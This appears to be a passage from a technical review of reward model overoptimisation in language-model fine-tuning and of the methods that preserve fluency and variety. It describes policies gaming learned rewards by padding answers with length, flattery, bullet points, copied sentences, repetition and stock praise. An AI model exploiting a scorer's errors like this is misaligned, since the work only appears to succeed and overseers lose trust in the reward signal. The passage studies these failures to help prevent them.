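Putting this back into the formula gives a gain of β × d at the peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
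| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

In this example, a policy that stops at 10 nats gets 95% of the possible gain with half the divergence of the best policy, so stopping somewhat early sacrifices little of the gain. Beyond 148 nats, the policy is worse than before training. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

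Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same, so their curves peaked later and higher. Raising β only from 0.4 to 0.5 would move the peak from 20 nats to 7.4 and reduce the gain there from 1.79 to 1.36. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that runs with different penalty weights had about the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Lambert writes in the textbook that a larger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, but they warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

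### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains why the policy gains less than the proxy score suggests, but it cannot explain a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If a text's proxy score is above average by some amount, its expected gold score is above average by that amount multiplied by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

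With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. A higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, however far the optimisation goes.

A different kind of error must therefore cause the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep raising its score for extra length well after the answer is complete. They report that policies sometimes wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

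The gold score is a single number for overall preference, not a direct measure of fluency, so it can fall because the answers are false even if their English is perfect. The gold model and the proxies are similar networks, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If none of them detects a fault in the prose, that fault can spread without lowering the gold score. Fluency may therefore start to fall before or after the gold score does.

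The shape of the curve does not seem to depend on this set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

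Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move K nats. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit on the gain, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to choose better responses. If p were 1, then 600 comparisons would support about 7 nats and 300,000 would support about 13. Five hundred times as much data would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%.

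The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of preference comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose with √(ln M), so more data helps, but slowly. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that an unchanged model had already written and did not train a policy, so their results do not show how the prose changes when training makes new kinds of text likely.

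### Fluent text as a symptom

In all these curves, the gold model's judgment counts as the truth. The human choices used to train a reward model can also be a poor proxy for good writing. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each dataset.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
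| Raters preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Summaries without false statements, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The policy mostly copied sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its output to human summaries by a wide margin. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's output, and selecting those sentences requires no model. A fluency measure would detect few problems in the policy's output, because people wrote most of the sentences.

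Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. First, they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. A model trained only to imitate human summaries paraphrased more, but only 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Second, copying is easy to check, so raters could work faster by mainly looking for copied sentences. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

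Starting the reward training from the imitation-trained model reduced copying to 6% of sentences for Reddit and 30% for news. But raters preferred the policy that copied more in 80% of comparisons for Reddit and 74% for news. In their later work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. Raters and researchers then agreed in 77% of comparisons. Each comparison was between two summaries, so chance agreement would be 50%.

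### Length, lists and bold text

Preference rewards also favour habits of presentation that don't harm the grammar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that give higher scores to longer answers with no more substance, bullet points where ordinary prose would suit better, flattery, and vague statements. These preferences may come from the training data, where longer answers are often more complete, raters may have liked flattering ones, and vague claims are harder to prove wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a similar preference for bold text.

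Some of this reflects real human taste, so only the part that goes beyond what people want is bias. To measure that part for length, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the team's reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on such a score can reward it for adding words that readers don't want.

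*BiasReducer* (2026) tests for the same excess, drawing on about 140,000 real comparisons between chatbot responses. It selects pairs in which the person chose the shorter response and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that always favored the longer response would get every pair wrong.

Correcting a bias can create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a significant length bias in every reward model it tested, though not always in the same direction. An older model often scored long correct answers above wrong ones, even though it did no better than chance when answers were their normal length. Some newer models, which developers had trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, tended to score short wrong answers above correct ones.

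Removing the length bias would not end overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence from the reference model, but quality still declined with further training, perhaps even more than before. It also reports that smaller models, and models allowed to diverge less from the reference, relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

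The evidence on stock phrasing is less direct. If a phrase raises the score in almost any context, a model can increase its reward by adding it to almost any response. This explains "worth watching" in the film reviews from Ramamurthy and colleagues' study, and probably the "compromise offer" in the overoptimised Reddit summaries. Both are extreme cases. The milder set phrases of chat assistants could arise in the same way, but the assistants may also have learned them from the examples they were trained to imitate.

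### When a KL penalty cannot help

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to texts that the reward model scores accurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the text's true quality and X is the reward model's error. They prove that the penalty can fail if X is occasionally enormous.

Their argument depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a policy writes texts with an error above t more often than the reference model does, so that they make up a share 1/t of its output. Each adds at least t to the reward, so the average reward rises by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The divergence needed for this depends on how rare such texts were to begin with:

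| Error threshold t | Share of output after training | KL if the original share was 1/t³ | KL if the original share was exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, shown in the third column, the divergence falls towards zero as t grows. A policy can therefore raise its average reward by any amount while the KL penalty stays tiny. With an exponential tail, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 1 nat.

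In the last row of the table, the policy would write as before 9,999 times out of 10,000 and produce an absurdly overrated text once. The average quality of its writing would be no better than before training. That is a serious failure if the aim was to improve the writing, but the prose would not be worse in general, and perplexity measured on a few hundred samples would probably not change.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can make the average quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. This holds when errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Whether either theorem describes real training depends on several assumptions.

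The researchers tested two public reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which means light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, but it found no sign of them.

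Many rewards have a maximum, so they cannot have heavy tails. An answer check gives 0 or 1, and a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1. A bounded reward can still favour broken text, as in the earlier example with three film-review continuations.

The first theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small divergence exist, and training has to find them by sampling. A text with a probability of one in a million would turn up about twice in two million episodes, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, but one with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly not appear. Kwa and colleagues themselves think training is more likely to lead to a large divergence than to one near zero.

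The weakest part of the reassuring theorem is its assumption that errors are independent of quality. Gao and colleagues observed a decline that would not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make the text worse. Dependence can do harm even without heavy tails. If a reward model scores excellent texts precisely but makes large errors on average ones, the highest scores will mostly go to overrated average texts. Dependence explains the decline better than heavy tails do, and the KL penalty cannot correct it because the penalty does not take quality into account.

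### Setting a limit on each reward

If a reward is useful only up to a point, training can aim for that point instead of the maximum. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the useful limit the proxy point, and look for it in a dialogue task where GPT-2 writes the next line of a conversation. They use two rewards. METEOR compares the reply's words and phrasing with those of the human reply, and accepts synonyms. The other reward measures whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

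The evaluation score averaged several other automatic metrics of wording and variety. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this score rose and then fell. The best combination of the two rewards differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, and raising one also changes the other.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding each reward at its proxy point. In simplified form, it maximises

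−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ ξᵢ × ( average reward i − target i )

The weights ξᵢ change during training. If a reward is below its target, its weight rises, so the policy is optimized more strongly for it. If the reward exceeds its target, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. With ordinary PPO, the weights are fixed, and both rewards can keep rising past the point where they are useful.

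This method had the highest evaluation score at the end of training and remained more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The evidence is limited to one small model and one task, and no people rated the replies.

With a single reward, setting a target adds little to what a KL penalty can do. The policy that reaches a given reward with the smallest divergence is also the policy that some penalty weight would produce, so choosing a target only selects the weight. In the film-review example, a target average reward of 0.76 gives the same policy as a penalty weight of 0.25, and 26% of that policy's output is repetition.

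Setting a separate minimum for fluency could do more. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general problem of raising one main reward while keeping others above fixed minimums. If a fluency check limits repetition in the film-review example to 5% of outputs, the best policy writes the fluent positive review 95% of the time and earns a reward of 0.81. This policy earns more than the penalised policy and produces far less repetition, but it diverges further from the reference model (1.27 nats instead of 0.71).

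The limits are hard to set. Moskovitz and colleagues found their proxy points by comparing the rewards with the evaluation score over ten training runs. They also developed a version that searches for these points within a single run, but it still requires measuring the evaluation score from time to time. For fluency, that score would have to come from human ratings or from a scorer that detects the faults this particular policy is learning. A limit gives the policy less incentive to exploit the scorer's errors than maximising the score would, but the policy can still meet the limit by writing badly in ways the scorer does not detect.

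## Other ways to keep the text fluent

Other methods protect fluency without scoring it. Some mix human-written text into the training updates or restrict what the reward can change. Others train the model toward a fixed distribution of texts or are applied only after training. Researchers tested many of these methods on small models, and few studies asked people to rate the results.

### Mixing human text into the updates

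A policy can go on learning to predict human text while reinforcement learning changes it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. They added a second term to the penalised reward R:

average of R(text) + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

Ouyang and colleagues added the ordinary pretraining objective, computed on passages from the original pretraining data, to the reinforcement-learning objective. They did this because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several language benchmarks, and a much larger KL penalty did not fully restore them. They aimed to preserve the model's abilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about fluency.

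The two safeguards penalise different changes. The pretraining term penalises a policy for making human text less probable, which corresponds to KL divergence with human text placed first. If a policy writes as before 90% of the time and produces a loop the other 10%, the log-probability of each human text falls by at most ln(1/0.9), about 0.1 nats, however long the text is. The KL penalty places the policy first, and that divergence would be about 0.5 nats for the 48-token loop described earlier, and more for text that is less probable under the reference model. A pretraining mix is therefore good at keeping human text probable, but weaker at preventing new kinds of bad text.

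In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such a mix on the French-to-German translation game, where the policy's English captions serve only as input to a German model. Their method, called supervised self-play, combined the task objective with continued imitation of human translations, much like the mixed loss for news summaries. They passed the German model's error back through the English words using the Gumbel-softmax approximation rather than policy gradients. Training with this approximation optimises the same kind of goal and causes the same drift.

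| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Surprise of the English | Photograph identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.39 | 15.68 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task objective only | 14.50 | 27.11 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| With imitation, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| With imitation, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| With imitation, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
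| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

The fourth column gives the average negative log-probability of the English under a separate language model. The last column gives how often an image-matching model picked the right photograph out of 20 from the English caption.

With a weight of 1, imitation kept the English from deteriorating without lowering the German score. With a weight of 0.1, the English still deteriorated, and with a weight of 5, the German score fell by almost three points. The right weight depends on the task and on the human text available, which here came from TED talks rather than photo captions. In a toy game where the models had only ten labelled examples to imitate, the language score became unstable late in training, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to them.

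### Retraining on the tuned model's output

Seeded iterated learning, the method in the table's last row, uses no human text after the initial training. Each round begins by copying the current policy. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the task for 4,000 steps and then translates French captions into English, always choosing the most probable word. The original, called the student, then trains for 200 steps to imitate these translations. The German model then adapts to the student's English for 300 steps, and the next round starts from there.

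The idea comes from research on how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than arbitrary exceptions. Lu and colleagues limited the number of imitation steps to get a similar effect, so that the student would learn the teacher's better translations without its odd wording.

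Their measurements support this explanation. After most imitation phases, the separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In the toy game, long imitation phases made the language worse when students imitated the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen words, presumably because the students had time to copy the quirks too. When the researchers stopped the rounds and continued with ordinary task training, the English score fell sharply, even after 60,000 steps, so drift was not limited to the first few updates.

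The scores make the English look better than it is. Its surprise fell below the level before fine-tuning, but that is expected when a student imitates the most probable words. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the policy wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare English captions in pairs. When the judges saw only the English, they preferred the model before fine-tuning to seeded iterated learning in 59% of comparisons, and to supervised self-play in 69%. When they also saw the French, they preferred each fine-tuned model to the original in 60%. This suggests that fine-tuning made the translations more accurate but the English slightly worse, though Lu and colleagues consider the ranking of these three models inconclusive.

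In this game, a KL penalty did worse than no safeguard for both the English and the German. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's entropy term, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over more wordings. But their reference model was a caption model that wasn't given the French sentence, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty that uses the policy's starting version as the reference.

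*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, compares the two methods again. Supervised self-play could collapse late in training, and seeded iterated learning left the policy worse at predicting human text, so the team combined the methods to reduce both weaknesses.

### Restricting the policy's actions

Zhao and colleagues applied the reward to the choice of content instead of the choice of words. In their dialogue system, one network reads the conversation c and picks a code z, and a second network turns the code into a reply x:

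p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(x | z), summed over all codes z

A code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. Nobody assigns meanings to the codes. Both networks learn to use them by imitating human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then changes only the network that picks the code. That network takes one action per reply instead of one per word, which also makes it easier to tell which actions earned the reward.

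Results from the negotiation over books, hats and balls:

| System | Perplexity on human dialogues | Reward | Different replies in 200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Words, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Codes, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Codes, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The system with codes started as the weaker negotiator but finished with almost the same reward as the system that learned on words, and it used more varied replies than before. Its perplexity still rose by about 0.14 nats per token, compared with 0.45 for the other system. The network that produces the words had not changed, so the increase must come from the system choosing different codes, probably ones that express tougher offers.

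In the booking task, BLEU against the human replies fell from 18.9 to 1.4 with word-level training and from 19.1 to 12.8 with codes. Zhao and colleagues also tried one imitation update for every 100 word-level reinforcement-learning updates. This brought back readable sentences, such as an offer to book a ticket, but limited the reward.

Leaving the word network unchanged protects fluency only for codes it has learned to handle. When the researchers used continuous numbers as codes, reinforcement learning was unstable and often diverged. They suspect that the policy had moved to codes absent from earlier training, for which the word network's output is undefined. The codes must also be varied enough for the policy to explore. Without a term that kept their distribution spread out during imitation, the best reward was 4.23 instead of 7.27. Both tasks cover a narrow range of content, and a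 code for an essay or computer program would have to carry far more information.

Ramamurthy and colleagues kept words as actions but removed the unlikely ones. Their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. A second copy of the policy ranks the possible next tokens, and the mask keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 90%. The policy can sample only from these tokens during training. If "greatly" has a probability of 0.001 after "The film was", the mask will probably exclude it, so no update can directly reinforce it there.

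The program replaces the masking copy with the current policy at regular intervals. Ramamurthy and colleagues think this is an advantage over the KL penalty, because the mask reflects what the policy has learned about the task. When they applied NLPO and plain PPO to models already trained by imitation, human raters scored NLPO higher on all four tasks they judged.

The mask is a poor substitute for the KL penalty, though. In one set of film-review runs without the penalty, perplexity rose from 32.2 to 36.8 with the mask and to 37.6 without it. This is probably because the mask changes with the policy. Once the policy often produces stock praise such as "worth watching", those words are among the probable tokens that the mask allows, and replacing the masking copy with a newer one makes them even less likely to be masked. If the policy can't do the task at the start, the mask will also remove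 the words it needs.

### Training towards a fixed distribution

Distribution matching trains the policy to produce each text with a frequency specified in advance. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) choose, from the distributions that meet a set of requirements, the one closest to the original model in KL divergence.

If every text has to pass a test, the target p is simply the original model's distribution ρ restricted to the texts that pass:

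p(text) = ρ(text) / (share of the original model's texts that pass), and zero for texts that fail

In the three-continuation example, suppose a review passes if the classifier scores it above 0.5. The fluent positive review and the repetition of "great" both pass, and they keep their original ratio of 25 to 5. The target therefore contains 83% fluent positive reviews and 17% repetition, with a mean reward of 0.83. A policy trained with a KL penalty to the same mean reward would write about 35% repetition, because the penalised objective gives more weight to higher-scoring text. Distribution matching ignores differences in score above the threshold, so the repetition remains but doesn't become more common relative to the good reviews.

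The requirements can also apply to the whole collection of texts. Khalifa and colleagues took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and set a target of 50%. The distribution closest to the original model's that meets this target multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman, relative to the other texts, by the same factor of about 12.5. Training raised the share of biographies about women to about 36%.

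The target distribution gives the probability of a text only up to an unknown constant, and a program can't sample from it directly. The policy therefore learns to imitate it through a modified policy gradient. Let P be the target before division by the constant Z that makes its probabilities add up to one. In the version from Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, each sampled text gets the weight

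P(text) / π(text) − Z = Z × ( p(text) / π(text) − 1 )

The weight is positive when the policy writes a text less often than the target share, and negative when it writes the text more often. If the target share of the repetition is 17% and the policy writes it 34% of the time, the update makes the repetition less likely, even though the repetition still has the highest classifier score.

### When distribution matching and the KL penalty coincide

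Training with a KL penalty also moves the policy towards a fixed distribution, the optimum π*. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat it as a kind of distribution matching in which the reward and β determine the target indirectly.

Both methods can have the same target. In the biography example, a reward of 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for any other, with β set to about 0.4, gives the factor of 12.5 and so the same optimum. Distribution matching calculates this factor from the desired 50%, while someone using a KL penalty would have to find the right β. If every text must meet a requirement, the penalised optimum approaches the target as β shrinks but never reaches it.

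Even with the same target p, penalised training minimises KL(π ‖ p), while distribution matching minimises KL(p ‖ π). The difference would not matter if the policy could match the target perfectly, because both divergences would be zero. Otherwise, a policy trained by distribution matching should keep more variety, but it may also write more texts that the target excludes.

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 17 tasks, each with a requirement such as containing a certain word or scoring well on a sentiment classifier. They compared their method, distribution matching, with plain REINFORCE and with a KL penalty in the style of Ziegler and colleagues. When the requirement was very positive text, REINFORCE produced phrases such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". The model trained with the KL penalty wrote correct English, but two sentences made up 80%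 of its 10,000 samples, one of them a website's message thanking readers for supporting journalism. The printed samples from distribution matching were ordinary and all different. Averaged over the 17 tasks, distribution matching stayed closest to the original model, but slightly fewer of its texts met the requirement than with the KL penalty.

The shortfall can be large when several requirements apply at once. When the target was biographies only of scientists, with half about women, 74.7% of the policy's biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. Khalifa and colleagues point out that repeating one suitable sentence would achieve complete success if quality and variety didn't matter.

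Training is also noisy, because a text that the policy rarely writes but the target strongly favours gets an enormous weight. Korbak and colleagues reduced this noise by subtracting Z. One of their tasks was to include the word "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in 10,000. With batches of 256 texts, the version with the subtraction used the word in half of its output after a million samples, while the version without it never reached that level. Both studies rely on automatic measures of divergence and repetition, so it is unknown how people would rate the prose.

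### Averaging weights and choosing among samples

Some methods leave the training alone and reduce the damage afterwards. Weight averaging combines the parameters of the original and tuned models:

new parameters = (1 − λ) × original parameters + λ × tuned parameters

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Neural networks are not linear, so averaging the parameters of two unrelated models would produce nonsense. Averaging usually works here because the tuned model started as a copy of the original. Developers only need to evaluate the model to try a new value of λ, whereas each new value of β requires another training run.

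Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) built a training method around this idea in *WARP*. They tuned several copies of a model separately, merged them, then moved the result part of the way back towards the starting point. This gave more reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary penalised training. Their main comparison used divergence as a proxy for possible damage from training, so the effect on the prose itself is uncertain.

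Best-of-n sampling leaves the original model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This can make any given text at most n times as probable, because the text must still appear among the n samples. If 0.22% of the original model's texts loop, the share Holtzman and colleagues measured, then at most 3.5% of best-of-16 results will loop, even if the reward model always scores loops highest.

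The divergence from the original model also has a simple limit:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n needed far less divergence than PPO for a similar gain. Best-of-n can still overoptimise, because a larger n gives overrated texts more chances to appear. In the three-continuation example, where 5% of the texts are repetition, best-of-4 returns repetition 19% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 56%.

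Best-of-n takes n times as much compute to generate each answer, and each further gain requires more extra samples than the last. It also can't find an answer that the original model practically never writes. A developer can avoid the extra compute per answer by training a policy to imitate the selected responses. However, best-of-n's strict limit on how common a text can become doesn't apply to the trained policy, because it may generalise from its examples in unexpected ways.

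### Fluent Norwegian from judges that write it poorly

The most direct evidence on fluency comes from Samuel and colleagues, who wanted to build a Norwegian chat assistant without any example conversations written by Norwegians. The usual solution is to machine-translate English conversations and train a model to imitate the translated answers. But translations carry traces of English phrasing, known as translationese, which the model also learns.

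Samuel and colleagues started with NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model extensively pretrained on Norwegian. They trained it for one pass over 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer in a chat format. After that, it learned only from its own answers. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 translated prompts. A judge model, Mistral Nemo, scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with an English answer written by a person. The algorithm turned the scores into advantages as GRPO does and applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01.

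For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model to imitate machine translations of the human-written answers. Five native speakers then compared the two models and Mistral Nemo itself on 100 prompts. They were told to judge only the language and to ignore accuracy, completeness and length. In the table, a model gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie.

| Model | Against reinforcement learning | Against imitation of translations | Against Mistral Nemo |
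|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Imitation of translations | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

The policy wrote much better Norwegian than the judge that had trained it. Its lead over the imitating model was smaller, and the annotators found the two equally fluent in a third of cases. Most of the remaining difference came from the imitating model's occasional translationese. For instance, it wrote that the Eurovision Song Contest takes place "på en natt i mai", a literal translation of "on one night in May" with a preposition that is ungrammatical there in Norwegian.

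This result occurs because imitation raises the probability of every phrase in its examples, including awkward ones the model would never have generated, while a policy gradient only reweights what the model already generates. NorMistral's Norwegian was good from the start. The judge has to score better answers higher, but it doesn't supply any of their wording.

If this explanation is right, the judge's own fluency should make little difference. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose Norwegian scored between 39.0% and 84.2% on the study's automatic fluency scorer. All eight policies scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with the judges' scores (0.07). In a longer run of about 60,000 samples, the policy's fluency stayed near 93% after the first 50 steps.

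Reinforcement learning also failed to repair damage from earlier training. Using machine-translated Norwegian instead of English for the 1,000 introductory conversations lowered the final fluency score from 94.2% to 91.0%, although all later training was the same. When the model was trained on the English conversations four times instead of once, the score was 92.8%. The researchers conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning preserves fluency but can't suddenly teach it.

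Samuel and colleagues say that the reward did not explicitly target fluency, but the judge's instructions included readability and lack of repetition as criteria, and capped the score at 2 for an English answer to a Norwegian question. A reward without these criteria might have preserved less fluency. The experiment compared reinforcement learning only with imitation of translated text. It shows that reinforcement learning can keep a model more fluent than imitation of flawed examples does, but imitation of good Norwegian prose might have done as well or better.

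### What developers report using

Several published model reports describe versions of these methods. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes adding a term during reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate selected high-quality text. This term resembles InstructGPT's pretraining mix. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of WARP and of a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling.

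DeepSeek used something close to a single round of seeded iterated learning for DeepSeek-R1 (2025). After a phase of reinforcement learning, it collected the tuned model's correct solutions, discarded the hard-to-read ones, and used the rest to retrain the original base model before a final phase of reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek excluded improbable tokens during sampling and applied the same mask when updating the policy, much as NLPO does. It reports that this helped keep the model's language consistent.

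These reports seldom isolate the effect of one method on fluency, and most cover open-weight models. The developers of the leading closed models generally publish too little about their training objectives for readers to tell which safeguards they use.

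## Variety, general ability and other properties that change

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even if every text it writes is fluent. The model may give nearly the same answer to everyone who asks a given question, or lose a skill that the reward did not measure. Tests of fluency do not detect these changes, some of which can happen while the prose improves.

### Why entropy falls

Researchers usually measure a policy's variety by its entropy, the average of −ln p over the policy's own choices, where p is the probability the policy gave to each choice. Entropy is zero if the policy always makes the same choice and highest if all choices are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over tokens.

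Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one policy-gradient step changes the entropy. With p for the probability of a choice, A for its advantage and η for the learning rate,

change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance( ln p, p × A )

Entropy falls when the choices that score well are mostly ones the policy already favoured, and rises when a rare choice scores well. Cui and colleagues tracked both sides of the formula, the change in entropy and the covariance, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers, and the two curves were very similar. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, which the model mostly answered correctly.

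The three-continuation film-review example shows that entropy and fluency can change independently. Entropy starts at 0.75 nats and first rises to about 0.9, because the most common text, the neutral review, scores below average. By step 50 entropy has dropped to 0.48, but 94% of the output is still fluent, down from 95% at the start. Around step 300, half of the output is the repetition of "great", yet entropy is back at about 0.7, so entropy near its starting value does not show that the text is still fluent.

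A pass/fail reward also makes the output less varied. Suppose the fluent positive review and the repetition both earn 1 and the neutral review earns 0. The gradient is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 on the positive review's logit and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 on the repetition's. The positive review's logit rises five times as fast for the same reward because that review was more common to begin with. Pretrained models usually write fluent text far more often than broken text, so this narrowing can remove broken text along with the variety.

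*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds the same imbalance in GRPO, where updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the fall in entropy does not depend on any particular algorithm.

### Variety in summaries and stories

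An early systematic comparison came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts by imitation, then continued with PPO, a learned reward and a KL penalty. They measured variety of wording with a version of distinct-n that corrects for length, and variety of meaning by how far apart the summaries lay when another model turned them into vectors. These are the results for their 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model:

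| Measure and training | Summaries of the same post | Summaries of different posts |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, imitation only | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Wording, with reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, imitation only | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Meaning, with reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The tuned policy wrote almost the same summary each time it saw a given post, which doesn't matter to someone who wants only one summary. Its summaries of different posts were as varied as before tuning. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, also lost variety across posts. Its variety scores fell from 0.86 to 0.69 for wording and from 0.73 to 0.63 for meaning. This loss across posts is more like the stock phrasing of overoptimised policies.

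In Kirk and colleagues' main experiments, which used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the tuned policy's summaries were less varied than the imitation model's, but GPT-4 judged them better. The study did not rate fluency separately, but the result suggests that variety fell without a matching decline in the quality of the prose.

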